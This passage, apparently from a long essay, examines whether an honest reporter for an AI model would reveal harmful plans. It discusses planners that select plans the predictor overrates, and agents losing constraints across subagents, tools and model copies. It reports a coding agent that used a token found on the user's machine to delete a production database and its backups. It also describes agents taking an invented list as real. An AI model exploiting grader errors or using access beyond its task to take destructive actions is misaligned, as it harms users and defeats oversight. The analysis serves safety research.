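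The other participant objects that ARC's predictor takes a complete sequence of actions as input, so a planner built on top of the same computation would receive its own plan before making it. The commenter suggests building the plan one action at a time. The network takes in the actions chosen so far, starting with none, and the planner head proposes the next one.

In this design, the reporter also helps train the planner, rather than only approving or rejecting finished plans. The planner proposes actions, and people use the reporter to learn the probable outcomes and how to value them. They then rate the actions, and the planner learns from their ratings.

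If the hope about the shared layers is right, the planner can no longer hide a harmful scheme from the reporter, and most of the case for a hidden treacherous turn disappears. Shimi largely accepts this. He concludes that his post basically argues that ELK is hard without access to the planner, and adds that ARC's report does not state that overseers need this access. Whether they have it may depend on the system's architecture and on how early the people responsible for safety get involved. Overseers without access still face the growing list of questions.

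Sharing the computation does not by itself stop the network from taking the shortcut. The shared layers might still stop tracking the real diamond once the feed is false, and then none of the three heads would have information about where it is. Training on ratings from people who care about the real diamond could discourage this by making it useful to track the diamond even when the camera does not show it. But this depends on how accurate the ratings are. If the raters rely on a reporter that answers "Yes" whatever happens to the diamond, they will give a plan that loses it the same high marks as a plan that keeps it safe.

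## Can a search over plans pick out what the predictor gets wrong?

Even a planner that only tries action sequences one by one can choose harmful plans more often than random choice would. It keeps the plans with the best forecasts, and a forecast may be good because the plan is good or because the predictor overrates it. Choosing a plan because the predictor overrates it is called model exploitation. This can happen whenever the predictor makes errors and the planner selects plans by their forecasts, whether or not the two share computation.

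### The optimizer's curse

Suppose each plan has a true value V, and the predictor gives it a score S = V + E, where E is the predictor's error. Across all plans, V and E are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The errors average zero, so the predictor is unbiased. What true value should we expect a plan with score s to have?

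V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of the score:

mean of V given S = s  =  mean of E given S = s  =  s/2.

A plan that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. Neyman (2023) gets the same result in *How much do you believe your results?*, using imaginary medical trials. The trials are unbiased, but if one finds that a treatment adds four healthy years of life for a given sum, officials should expect two. In general, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and E. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the expected true value is only a tenth of the score.

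A search makes this worse because it selects plans with high scores. If a planner picks the best-scoring of 100 random plans, that plan scores about 3.5 on average and has a true value of about 1.8. With 10,000 plans, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7. The larger search finds a better plan, but the predictor overrates it by more.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that people who take unbiased estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment. For example, if three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation, which raised the expected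 disappointment for options one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54.

Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate for how good such options usually are. In the first example, this halves every score. The ranking stays the same, so the planner chooses the same plan, but the forecast is now right on average. If the predictor makes this adjustment, a perfect reporter will give people the adjusted figure, and the curse does no harm. But the adjustment works only if the predictor accurately models its own errors.

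### A rare defect among many plans

Suppose the hospital group's planner considers 10,000 ways to cut storage costs. Ten of them also delete a folder that some machine needs. The predictor counts the storage saved but misses the machine, so this defect raises a plan's score by 2 standard deviations. The scores of the other plans follow a standard normal distribution. On average, this many plans score above each threshold:

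| Score | Ordinary plans | Defective plans | Share with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Above 2 | 227 | 5 | 2% |
| Above 3 | 13.5 | 1.6 | 11% |
| Above 4 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 42% |
| Above 5 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 82% |

Only one plan in a thousand has the defect, but a planner that takes the best-scoring plan will pick a defective one about three times in ten, even though it has no information about the folder or the machine. This happens because a high threshold removes nearly all the ordinary plans but a smaller proportion of the defective ones, whose scores start higher.

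If the manager asks whether the winning plan will stop any machine from working, a perfect reporter answers "No", because the predictor has missed the machine. The predictor could do much better with a little more information. Suppose it had the rate of such defects, one plan in a thousand, and the amount a defect raises the score, but could not tell which plans were affected. It would then estimate a 42 per cent chance of a defect in a plan scoring above 4, which is high enough to prompt a second look.

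Past a certain point, a higher score can mean a lower expected true value. In another of Neyman's examples, half the trials have errors with standard deviation 1 and half have errors with standard deviation 3, and the reader cannot tell which are which. As the measured result rises from 2 to 4, the expected true value falls, because the trial is increasingly likely to be a noisy one. If the size of the errors varies more widely, the expected value peaks at a measured result of about 2.8 and never returns to that level.

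The harm from a long search depends on how common extreme errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies the case where a plan's true value and the predictor's error are independent. If the error has a light tail, meaning that large errors become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve, harder selection keeps producing better plans. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, very hard selection produces plans that are no better on average than a random plan, because it selects almost entirely for large errors.

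Under independence, selection never does worse than a random choice, but Thomas and Kwa accept that independence is a strong assumption. One critic objects that a measure usually works well in the conditions it was chosen for and badly elsewhere. The discussion under the post also includes a counterexample in which the predictor makes no errors about very good or very bad plans, and bell-curve errors with standard deviation 2 about middling ones. Very good plans are rarer than large errors about middling ones, so an extreme score almost always belongs to a middling plan, and the search does worse than it would if the predictor were less accurate about the best plans.

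### When a longer search finds a worse plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in planners that use learned predictors. Their predictors are latent world models, networks that forecast how a compressed code for a camera image will change after a series of actions. In the main task, called Wall, the plan must move an agent through a door between two simulated rooms to a place shown in a goal image.

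The standard planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws 300 action sequences at random, has the model forecast where each will end, and keeps the 30 whose forecast endings are closest to the goal. It then fits a distribution to those 30, draws 300 new sequences from it, and repeats the process for 30 iterations in total. The final plan is the average of the last distribution. Tian and colleagues ran the planner on 148 Wall problems and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration.

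The success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost, which measures how far from the goal the model expects the plan to end, kept falling through the first 30 iterations. The final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Tian and colleagues call such failures adversarial plans, by analogy with images adjusted until a classifier mislabels them. Here the planner produces them by keeping whatever has the lowest predicted cost, without an adversary.

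Tian and colleagues also found that, at iteration 10 of the search, about 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 per cent did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's error.

Tian and colleagues traced the error to the training data. In the camera frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicts that an action will move the agent half as far as it does, though its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner therefore finds plans whose actions are too large. When they trained the model further on corrected labels, the success rate rose to 0.82 and only 5 per cent of the solved problems were later lost.

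### What an honest reporter would say about these plans

These world models have no reporter, but the experiment shows what information one would have. Suppose a direct translator reads the model's forecast for a final plan that fails on Wall, and someone asks whether the agent will reach the goal. The translator would honestly answer "Yes", because the forecast shows the agent at the goal.

Checking the model's confidence would not help much. Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate failing plans from successful ones on problems that an earlier plan had solved. They used a measure where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect separation. The model's predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Distance from the nearest training example got 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other tests for unfamiliar inputs got 0.56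 and 0.63. The forecasts looked ordinary, and on Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a forecast ending as close to the training data as a real image would be.

On 61 Wall problems, Tian and colleagues could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed. In every case, the model predicted that the failing plan would end closer to the goal. A person who asked an honest reporter which plan would end closer would have received the wrong answer each time.

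Looking at the actions as well as the forecast helped a little. On Wall, some failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data, and counting these raised the separation to 0.63. On Cube, the separation stayed at 0.56 or below, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicts.

### How common is the problem?

Wall is one of the worst cases. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, including a second common planner called MPPI. The table gives the success rate of the final plan without and with a check that they designed, and the share of problems that the planner alone solved at some point and then lost:

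| Task | World model | Planner | Success alone | Success with the check | Solved, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 0.24 | 0.55 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.39 | 0.76 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 0.37 | 0.41 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 0.56 | 0.94 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 0.62 | 0.72 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 0.64 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.71 | 0.75 | 14% |
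| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 0.82 | 0.81 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 0.77 | 0.81 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 0.67 | 0.52 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0% |

Six of the thirteen lose little or nothing, so a long search against an imperfect model does not always end badly. The other seven include all three world models and both planners, so no single model or planner explains the failures.

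Some planning failures don't come from the predictor's errors. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied controllers that execute only the first part of a plan before planning again. If such a plan is scored by its final state, the score is based on a state the controller never directly reaches. On two tasks, PushT and TwoRoom, scoring the part the controller executes fixed the failures. This doesn't explain the results in the table, because the simulator executed the whole plan in those tests.

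Planning again can also make up for a poor search. In the usual Wall test, the search stops after ten iterations and the agent may make a second plan if the first fails. CEM then succeeds 88 per cent of the time without the check and 89 per cent with it. But an agent may not get a second attempt if it deleted an archive on the first.

### Reading the actions back from the forecast

The check works because a plan contains both a forecast and the actions meant to bring it about. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer which action leads from one state to the next. They then applied it to the states in the model's forecast and compared the inferred actions with those in the plan. The planner penalizes a plan when the two don't match, for example when the forecast shows the agent moving a short way but the plan contains a very large action.

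Their models forecast one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same state. The network therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions, and the check compares that with the planned sum. Tian and colleagues call this a round-trip check. It leaves the world model unchanged and adds at most 3.1 per cent to the planning time. On Wall, it raised the success rate after 30 iterations from 0.39 to 0.76. It did not significantly improve the planners that had lost little, and several of them did somewhat worse with it.

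The check detects forecasts that do not fit the plan's own actions, but many forecasts that omit a harm would pass it. If the hospital group's agent plans to delete the archive, its predictor forecasts a system without the archive and with everything else in order. The action inferred from that forecast is "delete the archive", which matches the plan. The forecast omits that a scanner will stop working, but it still passes because the omission does not conflict with anything in the plan or the forecast.

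### Can a predictor be too accurate to exploit?

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* that, in a strict sense, only a predictor that ranks every course of action correctly leaves nothing to exploit.

They compare two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. One, T, describes the real environment, and the other, T′, is the predictor's version. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The pair of models is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

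J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, the predictor ranks π′ above π even though π is better. The definition concerns the order of policies rather than the size of the prediction errors, because a planner uses the order to choose a policy.

The first result covers non-stationary policies, which may choose differently at different times even in the same situation. If a planner can use any such policy, every pair of models is exploitable unless the models rank all policies identically or at least one of them makes all policies equally good. Restricting the planner to policies that do not change over time does not help, and neither does restricting it to policies that are close to the best possible.

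The result is less alarming than it sounds. It shows that a misranked pair exists, but a planner may never come across it, and the two policies may differ by a trivial amount. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε and count only pairs on which the two models disagree by more than ε in both directions. For a given tolerance, they calculate a safe horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead a planner can look without any such disagreement:

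H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The predictor's worst error, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states, after any action in any state. With a tolerance ε of 1 and a worst error of 1 per cent, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.01 per cent extends the horizon to only 101 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of ε/δ.

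The formula guarantees very little when the predictor has blind spots. Since δ is the worst error anywhere, it rises to 1 if the predictor assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome in even one situation, however accurate it is elsewhere. The safe horizon then falls to 1 + ε, which is barely more than one step when the tolerance is small. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a planner may be safe well beyond that horizon. But relying on the guarantee requires knowing δ, which people cannot learn from a predictor whose outputs give no sign of the mistake.

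### Should an agent aim for a high score at all?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that the mistake comes earlier, in building an agent whose goal is a high score. Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If training succeeds in making the actor aim for the highest grade, it will look for anything that makes the grader return a high number, including plans that fool the grader. Replacing the grader with a perfect reporter doesn't remove the problem, and Turner's list of designs to abandon includes a search for plans for which a direct translator reports that the diamond is safe.

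To illustrate this, Turner imagines two children. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about getting a high rating from his model of his mother. At first they behave alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and that spending time near the teacher raises his rating. Eventually he finds plans that get an enormous rating without any schoolwork. The first child may also make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for plans that exploit them.

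Turner objects to an agent whose only goal is a high grade and to any search through all possible plans for the highest score, but not to comparing a few plans and choosing the one that seems best. An agent that thought about its own methods could predict that an exhaustive search would find a plan that fools it, and could choose another method. In the storage example, a planner that considers only five random plans has at most about a 1 in 200 chance of coming across the defect.

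Critics have questioned whether Turner's alternative, an agent with values of its own, is any safer. If those values are slightly wrong, the agent will pursue them at people's expense. To instil the right values, people have to judge the agent's behaviour correctly during training, and people who could do that reliably might also be able to build a reliable grader. One critic and a defender of Turner's view eventually agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, though the defender still preferred the agent with its own values.

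Another critic points out that people come to believe dangerous ideas while honestly trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and come across as many dangerous ones. Also, if long searches produce better plans, developers who give them up may lose out to developers who don't.

For harms that the model does not know about, the most useful objection concerns the first child. He might read that brain surgery can cure distraction and ask a friend to operate on him, because his mistaken picture of the world leads him to greatly overrate the plan. Turner agrees that this could happen, but replies that the child is not seeking out such errors. That seems right, though it limits the argument. Better aims remove one reason for an agent to hunt for the predictor's mistakes, but the mistakes remain, and even an agent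 sincerely searching for good plans will favour those that the predictor overrates.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Engineers have several ways to make a search less likely to exploit its predictor's errors. A common one is to train an ensemble, a group of predictors that differ in their starting weights or training data, and compare their forecasts. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), strong disagreement suggests that the models are extrapolating beyond their training data. The planner can then lower the score of any plan on which they disagree. Other methods have a single model estimate its own uncertainty and require plans to stay safe even if its forecasts are off by that much.

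Tian and colleagues tried a penalty for disagreement among five predictors, the released one and four that they had retrained. On Wall, it raised the success rate from 0.39 to 0.61, still well below the rate with the round-trip check. Retraining on the same data can reproduce the same mistake, which likely explains the shortfall. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* argues that averaging enough independent evaluations would smooth out even heavy-tailed errors, but that real independence is very hard to get.

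Both methods fail when the predictor is confidently wrong. In a blind spot, the predictor by definition has no sign that it is wrong, so there is no uncertainty to penalise. An ensemble helps only if at least one member is uncertain about the forecast. If none of the hospital group's predictors has encountered a scanner that needs a folder to exist, they will all predict that deleting the archive is safe.

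A penalty may even shift the search towards blind spots. Suppose two plans carry equal risks, but the predictor partly detects the first risk and misses the second entirely. The penalty lowers the first plan's score and leaves the second's unchanged. The penalty is still worthwhile if it removes more bad plans than it lets through, but an honest reporter cannot warn anyone about the bad plans that remain.

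Retraining deals with the errors themselves. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how planners push a model into situations that were rare or absent in its training data, where its errors are large and accumulate over a plan. It proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model further on them. This can remove even a confident error, because the correction comes from outside the model. But it requires finding out what the plans actually do, and a simulator that leaves out the scanner will not show that the scanner fails.

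### Searching less hard

The simplest remedy is to stop the search early. On Wall, stopping at the best point raises the success rate from 0.39 to 0.56. Tian and colleagues had to execute plans on separate problems to find that point, because it can't be identified from the predicted cost.

Another approach lets the search run but penalises it for moving too far from ordinary behaviour. When developers train a language model on human ratings, they often add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this works well if errors in the ratings have light tails. If the tails are heavy, the trained model can get a very high average rating without being any more useful than the original. It can do this by giving a tiny probability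 to outputs with enormous errors, which raises the average rating a lot but barely changes the KL divergence. Kwa also points to a later result by Cassidy Laidlaw that limits the damage with a stricter measure of distance. Under that measure, however, the trained model cannot become vastly more likely than the original to do anything, including useful things the original almost never does.

A planner can also choose at random from the best-scoring plans instead of taking the top one. In the storage example, a random choice from the top 1 per cent of plans has the defect about 4 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the single best-scoring plan. Whatever errors the predictor makes, a random choice from the top 1 per cent can make any kind of plan at most 100 times as likely as it was among all the plans. Unlike an ensemble or an uncertainty penalty, this protects people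 even when the predictor is confidently wrong, because it doesn't depend on detecting the error. However, the planner also gives up some of the best plans.

Searching less hard protects against harmful plans only if they are rare to begin with. If an archive looks unused and is the obvious thing to delete, most ordinary plans for saving storage may delete it, and a plan chosen at random from them probably will too. In that case the search has not picked out the error, so searching less hard will not avoid it.

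## What if the harm is done by a subagent, a tool or another AI system?

So far, one system has made the plan and carried it out, but AI agents often hand parts of a task to subagents, which are other AI systems that follow the agents' instructions. Agents also call tools that other people wrote, and other companies' systems act on their output. A perfect reporter for the first agent gives that agent's best belief about what these systems will do, and the agent may have very little evidence for that belief.

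*MS-Eval* (2026) describes how coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor divide work. A main agent, or orchestrator, writes an instruction for each subagent. The subagent works with a restricted set of tools and its own context window (the text a model can read at one time), then returns its results. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the orchestrator does not receive the reasoning behind those results. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but it limits the orchestrator's information about the subtask to the instruction it wrote and the results it received.

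### What the instruction leaves out or gets wrong

Suppose the hospital group's agent knows that the clinic needs its old scans. It tells a subagent to delete every scan that nobody at the main hospital has opened for two years, but forgets to mention the clinic. The subagent honestly reports that it knows of no harm. The group's agent may also honestly report that the clinic's scans are safe, because it assumes that the subagent will spare them.

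*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) counted omissions of this kind. Seven models built AI agents for business tasks, such as checking contracts against company policy. In one setup, an orchestrator interviewed a simulated customer and then instructed a coding subagent. The orchestrator had been told the exact name of the data field that would contain any attached files. In 29 of the 126 builds that involved attachments, the orchestrator never passed the name on, and the finished program did not read the field. One program looked for the contract under three other names and never found it.

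The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never lost the name, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of 18 builds. Better models may fix much of this problem. However, a missing exception or warning is harder to count than a missing name, because a script can search for an exact name.

An agent can also lose a constraint before it delegates anything. When its context window fills up, the software around it often replaces older text with a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) warns that the summary may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". It cites an incident in which this happened and the agent took destructive actions against its user's explicit wishes. A reporter may not be able to recover an instruction that has been dropped.

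Sometimes the orchestrator adds something false. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models from 2025 for facts such as the release years of books. Either a single agent searched the web itself, or an orchestrator had to send each question to a subagent running the same model. Both arrangements averaged 77 per cent on facts from before the models' training data ended. On later facts, the single agent averaged 75 per cent and the orchestrator with subagents averaged 66 per cent.

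One question was about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title, and the subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. A perfect reporter for the subagent would therefore have confirmed the answer.

### What the result leaves out

Stojanovska and colleagues also studied cases where a website refused to open a page. The single agent saw the refusal and could try elsewhere, and it answered 73 per cent of the affected questions correctly. When delegation was compulsory, the orchestrator learned of the refusal only if the subagent mentioned it, and 54 per cent of the answers were correct.

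They then told subagents to report every page they could not open. On questions about recent economic growth, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35 to 44 per cent, still far below the single agent's 89 per cent. GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 73 to 64 per cent.

A subagent can see that a page failed to open, but it may have no sign that a side effect matters. This is because subagents generally cannot see the full task, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes. For example, a subagent that renames a folder while moving files has no reason to mention the change unless it knows that a scanner looks for the old name.

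### A tool that does more than its user expects

In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also affected PocketOS's customers. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token on the user's machine for Railway, which hosted the database. It used the token to send a deletion command.

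Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a database on Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. The command also made the backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

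PocketOS's founder did not know that the token could delete stored data, according to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026). Railway knew how its command worked. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another database deleted that month, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window covers only deletions through the website and quotes documentation that describes deletion by a program as permanent. The agent could therefore have discovered the harm. It might have checked the documentation if someone had asked it "Can we undo this?", but the command ran without a confirmation step at which anyone could have asked.

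### How errors become harder to find

When agents work in sequence, each one builds on the previous one's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that turned companies' financial filings into reports. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst made calculations, a writer produced the text, and a reviewer checked it for consistency without access to the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output.

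The paper illustrates the effect with Boeing's costs. If the researcher gives $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent rise, the writer blames the supply chain, and the reviewer approves the coherent paragraph. A perfect reporter for the writer would confirm the rise, because the writer has no reason to doubt it. In the experiment, GPT-4o flagged 72 per cent of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 51 per cent in the final report. It did not have the filings in either case.

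In a second experiment, 60.7 per cent of the false figures survived when nobody checked the work, 58.4 per cent when a program checked the final report, and 16.2 per cent when it checked every handoff. The comparison somewhat favours early checks, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also passed corrections to the next agent. The program also had the correct figures to compare against, and nobody has an equivalent reference for a side effect they have not foreseen.

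*OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error at the start of chains with three to seven stages, in 750 runs with Claude models. When the error was a failed tool call, the agent redid the calculation by hand, so the error did not corrupt any later stage. Errors of three other kinds, including contradictory outputs and premature actions, corrupted every later stage. The agent probably recovered from failed calls because it could see that they had failed.

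Several agents can come to believe something that one of them made up. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. It comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. Perfect reporters for these agents would probably have reported that the list existed, so matching reports from several agents can all repeat one mistake.

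### Three honest reports and one harm

Different systems may also know different parts of the truth. Suppose the group's agent knows that the clinic needs the old scans, and that a backup company keeps a full copy that the clinic can open. The agent therefore plans to delete the hospital's own copy. It also tells a subagent to tidy the list of folders that the backup company copies every night. The subagent sees that the scan folder is due for deletion and takes it off the list. The backup company's system then erases its copy, as it does whenever a customer removes a folder.

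The scans are gone, although each system had a sensible reason for what it did. If the group's agent had kept the originals, or the subagent had left the list alone, the clinic would still have them. The manager could ask each system a general question, "Will what you are doing harm anyone?", or a narrower one:

| System | Answer to the general question | Narrower question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
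| The group's agent | "No, the clinic can use the backup." | "What does that depend on?" | "The backup company keeping its copy." |
| The subagent | "No, there will be nothing left to copy." | "Which folders are you taking off the list?" | "The old scans, among others." |
| The backup company's system | "No, the customer has the originals." | "What do you do with your copy when a folder comes off the list?" | "I erase it." |

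The question about erasing is the most likely to expose the danger, but the manager would need the other two answers to see why it matters. She would also need to word it carefully. If she asked the backup company's system "Will you keep the scans?" before the subagent changed the list, it would honestly answer yes. Besides asking what the system expects to happen, she has to ask what it does when a folder comes off the list.

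All three answers to her general question are no. The reasons are more useful, because the group's agent is relying on the backup while the backup company's system is relying on the originals. The answers in the last column would reveal the loss of the scans if someone combined them, even though none of the three knows about it. Logicians call what follows from the combined information of several parties their distributed knowledge.

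### Can the systems pool their own knowledge?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 decisions that required combining facts. In one, four agents must discuss and choose where people should go in an emergency. Before the discussion, all four receive facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also receives one fact that the others don't, such as that a dam upstream is about to release water.

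Groups reached the right decision 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents that had all the facts. The agents could use a fact once it was stated, but they did not try to find out what others might know. Structured communication helped substantially. Task selection partly explains the gap before discussion, since Li and colleagues kept most tasks only if GPT-4.1 could solve them with all the facts and failed with some missing. But groups could still have solved those tasks by sharing what they knew.

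People have the same difficulty. In three of the tasks, human groups got 38.5 per cent right after discussion, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time discussing facts they all had than facts only one member had.

These results suggest that it is better to send every report to one reader, whether a person or a model, than to let the systems talk among themselves. The reader would still have a harder task than the single agents in the experiment, which received a short list of facts and a fixed set of answers. The manager would first have to find out which systems are involved, and then which of their thousands of routine actions are relevant to the scans.

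### Which system had the information?

What more reporting can achieve depends on where the missing information was:

| Who had it | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The overseen model knew or could have found out | The orchestrator has the field name but does not pass it on; the coding agent does not read Railway's documentation | Questions to that model, or a search before it acts |
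| Another system or its owner knew | A subagent meets a page it cannot open; Railway knows how its command works | Questions to that system or its owner |
| No system knew, but together they had all the facts | The backup company erases the last copy of the scans | Combining answers from all the systems |
| No system knew, and a fact was missing | A scanner needs a folder that every system thinks is useless | An investigation or a test outside these systems |

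Someone can also split a harmful task on purpose so that each system receives only a harmless-looking part.

### What the remedies miss when another company owns the system

The most direct remedy is to give every system a reporter, so that the manager could question the subagent and the backup company's system as well as the group's agent. But ARC's kind of reporter uses the model's internal computation, and Reid and colleagues note that one organisation cannot normally inspect another's agents. The backup company could run the reporter itself and send the answers, but the hospital group would then have to trust the company to run it properly and withhold nothing important. Cryptographic methods can prove a particular claim, such as that a buyer has enough money, without revealing the data behind it, though someone still has to think of the claim.

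Records of who instructed whom make omissions easier to trace, but even full records prevent harm only if someone reads them in time. A log of the orchestrator's messages would show that it never mentioned the field name, and a log of the list changes would show who removed the scan folder. According to Reid and colleagues, tracing can still fail because the record is incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify, or because no decisive step exists and the harm came from many reasonable actions combined. The backup example is of this last kind. When work crosses between companies, each normally keeps its own logs, so the hospital group's record would stop at the change to the list.

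A contract between systems can require each one to supply specific information and list its side effects. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a travel assistant passes a request to a booking agent. If the request is free text, the booking agent guesses the departure city and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport, whereas a form would have two empty fields that prompt it to ask. A form for the backup service could include the line "Removing a folder erases existing copies". *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that structured handoffs reliably improved accuracy, although most failures that the agents could not recover from began with a flawed plan from the first agent.

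However, a contract lists only the side effects that the people writing it know about, so it would omit the scanner that needs a folder. Two companies may also read the same words differently. Reid and colleagues give the examples of "deadline" and "authorised" on a form. If the other company breaks the contract, the hospital group may win compensation without getting the scans back.

Limiting the permissions an agent delegates works even when nobody foresees the harm. The agent can pass on only the permissions a subtask needs, and the system can check them again before each important action. At PocketOS, the token gave access to the whole account. Railway also offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits Railway did not make the right choice obvious.

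In the backup example, though, the subagent needs permission only to edit a list. The backup company's system does the erasing with its own permissions. The hospital group does not control those permissions and may be unable to reverse the erasure. The group still controls its own copy and could, for example, keep the originals until the list has changed and the clinic has confirmed that it can still open the backup.

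## Can many copies of a model cause harm that no copy represents?

The systems in the backup example did different jobs and knew different things, but many copies of a single model can also cause harm. Developers run many copies, or instances, of a popular model at once. Each instance has its own conversation or task and normally sees nothing of the others. Small risks can add up across instances, all the instances can make the same mistake, or they can affect one another through something they share, such as a market or an energy supply. In each case, a perfect reporter for one instance may correctly report that that instance's conversation is safe.

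### One in a million, a billion times

Suppose a model answers questions about medicines, and one conversation in a million leads someone to take a dangerous dose. If a user asks whether the advice could hurt her, the reporter says "Almost certainly not", which is honest and sensible. Over a billion conversations, though, the expected number of dangerous doses is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000.

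If the cases are independent, the total will almost certainly fall between 900 and 1,100, even though nobody can tell which conversations will go wrong. Tiny but certain harms add up too. If every answer takes three seconds longer to read than it needs to, a billion answers waste about 95 years of people's time.

An instance can still be right to give an answer that carries a one-in-a-million risk. If harms and benefits both add up across instances, multiplying them by a billion doesn't change which is larger. An instance that correctly weighs its own tiny risk against the good its answer does will therefore make the same choice as someone who looks at the total. It goes wrong if it treats the risk as zero, and people may make the same mistake when they hear "Almost certainly not".

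The total changes how much effort the risk deserves. A million dollars would be far too much to spend on making one conversation safer, but if the money prevents all thousand cases, the cost is $1,000 per case.

The instance's estimate may also be wrong, and it cannot detect the error from one conversation. If the true rate is five in a million, 5,000 people will take a dangerous dose. Tests before release can miss the difference unless they are very large. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million conversations without a single case.

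### Ten opinions from one adviser

People often guard against mistakes by asking for a second opinion. This works if the advisers err on different questions. Suppose that ten advisers are each wrong on one question in ten. They may be independent, they may be perfect copies of one another, or they may share half their errors, so that one question in twenty fools them all and their other mistakes are independent:

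| Ten advisers | Average number wrong | Six or more wrong | All ten wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 question in 6,800 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Sharing half their errors | 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
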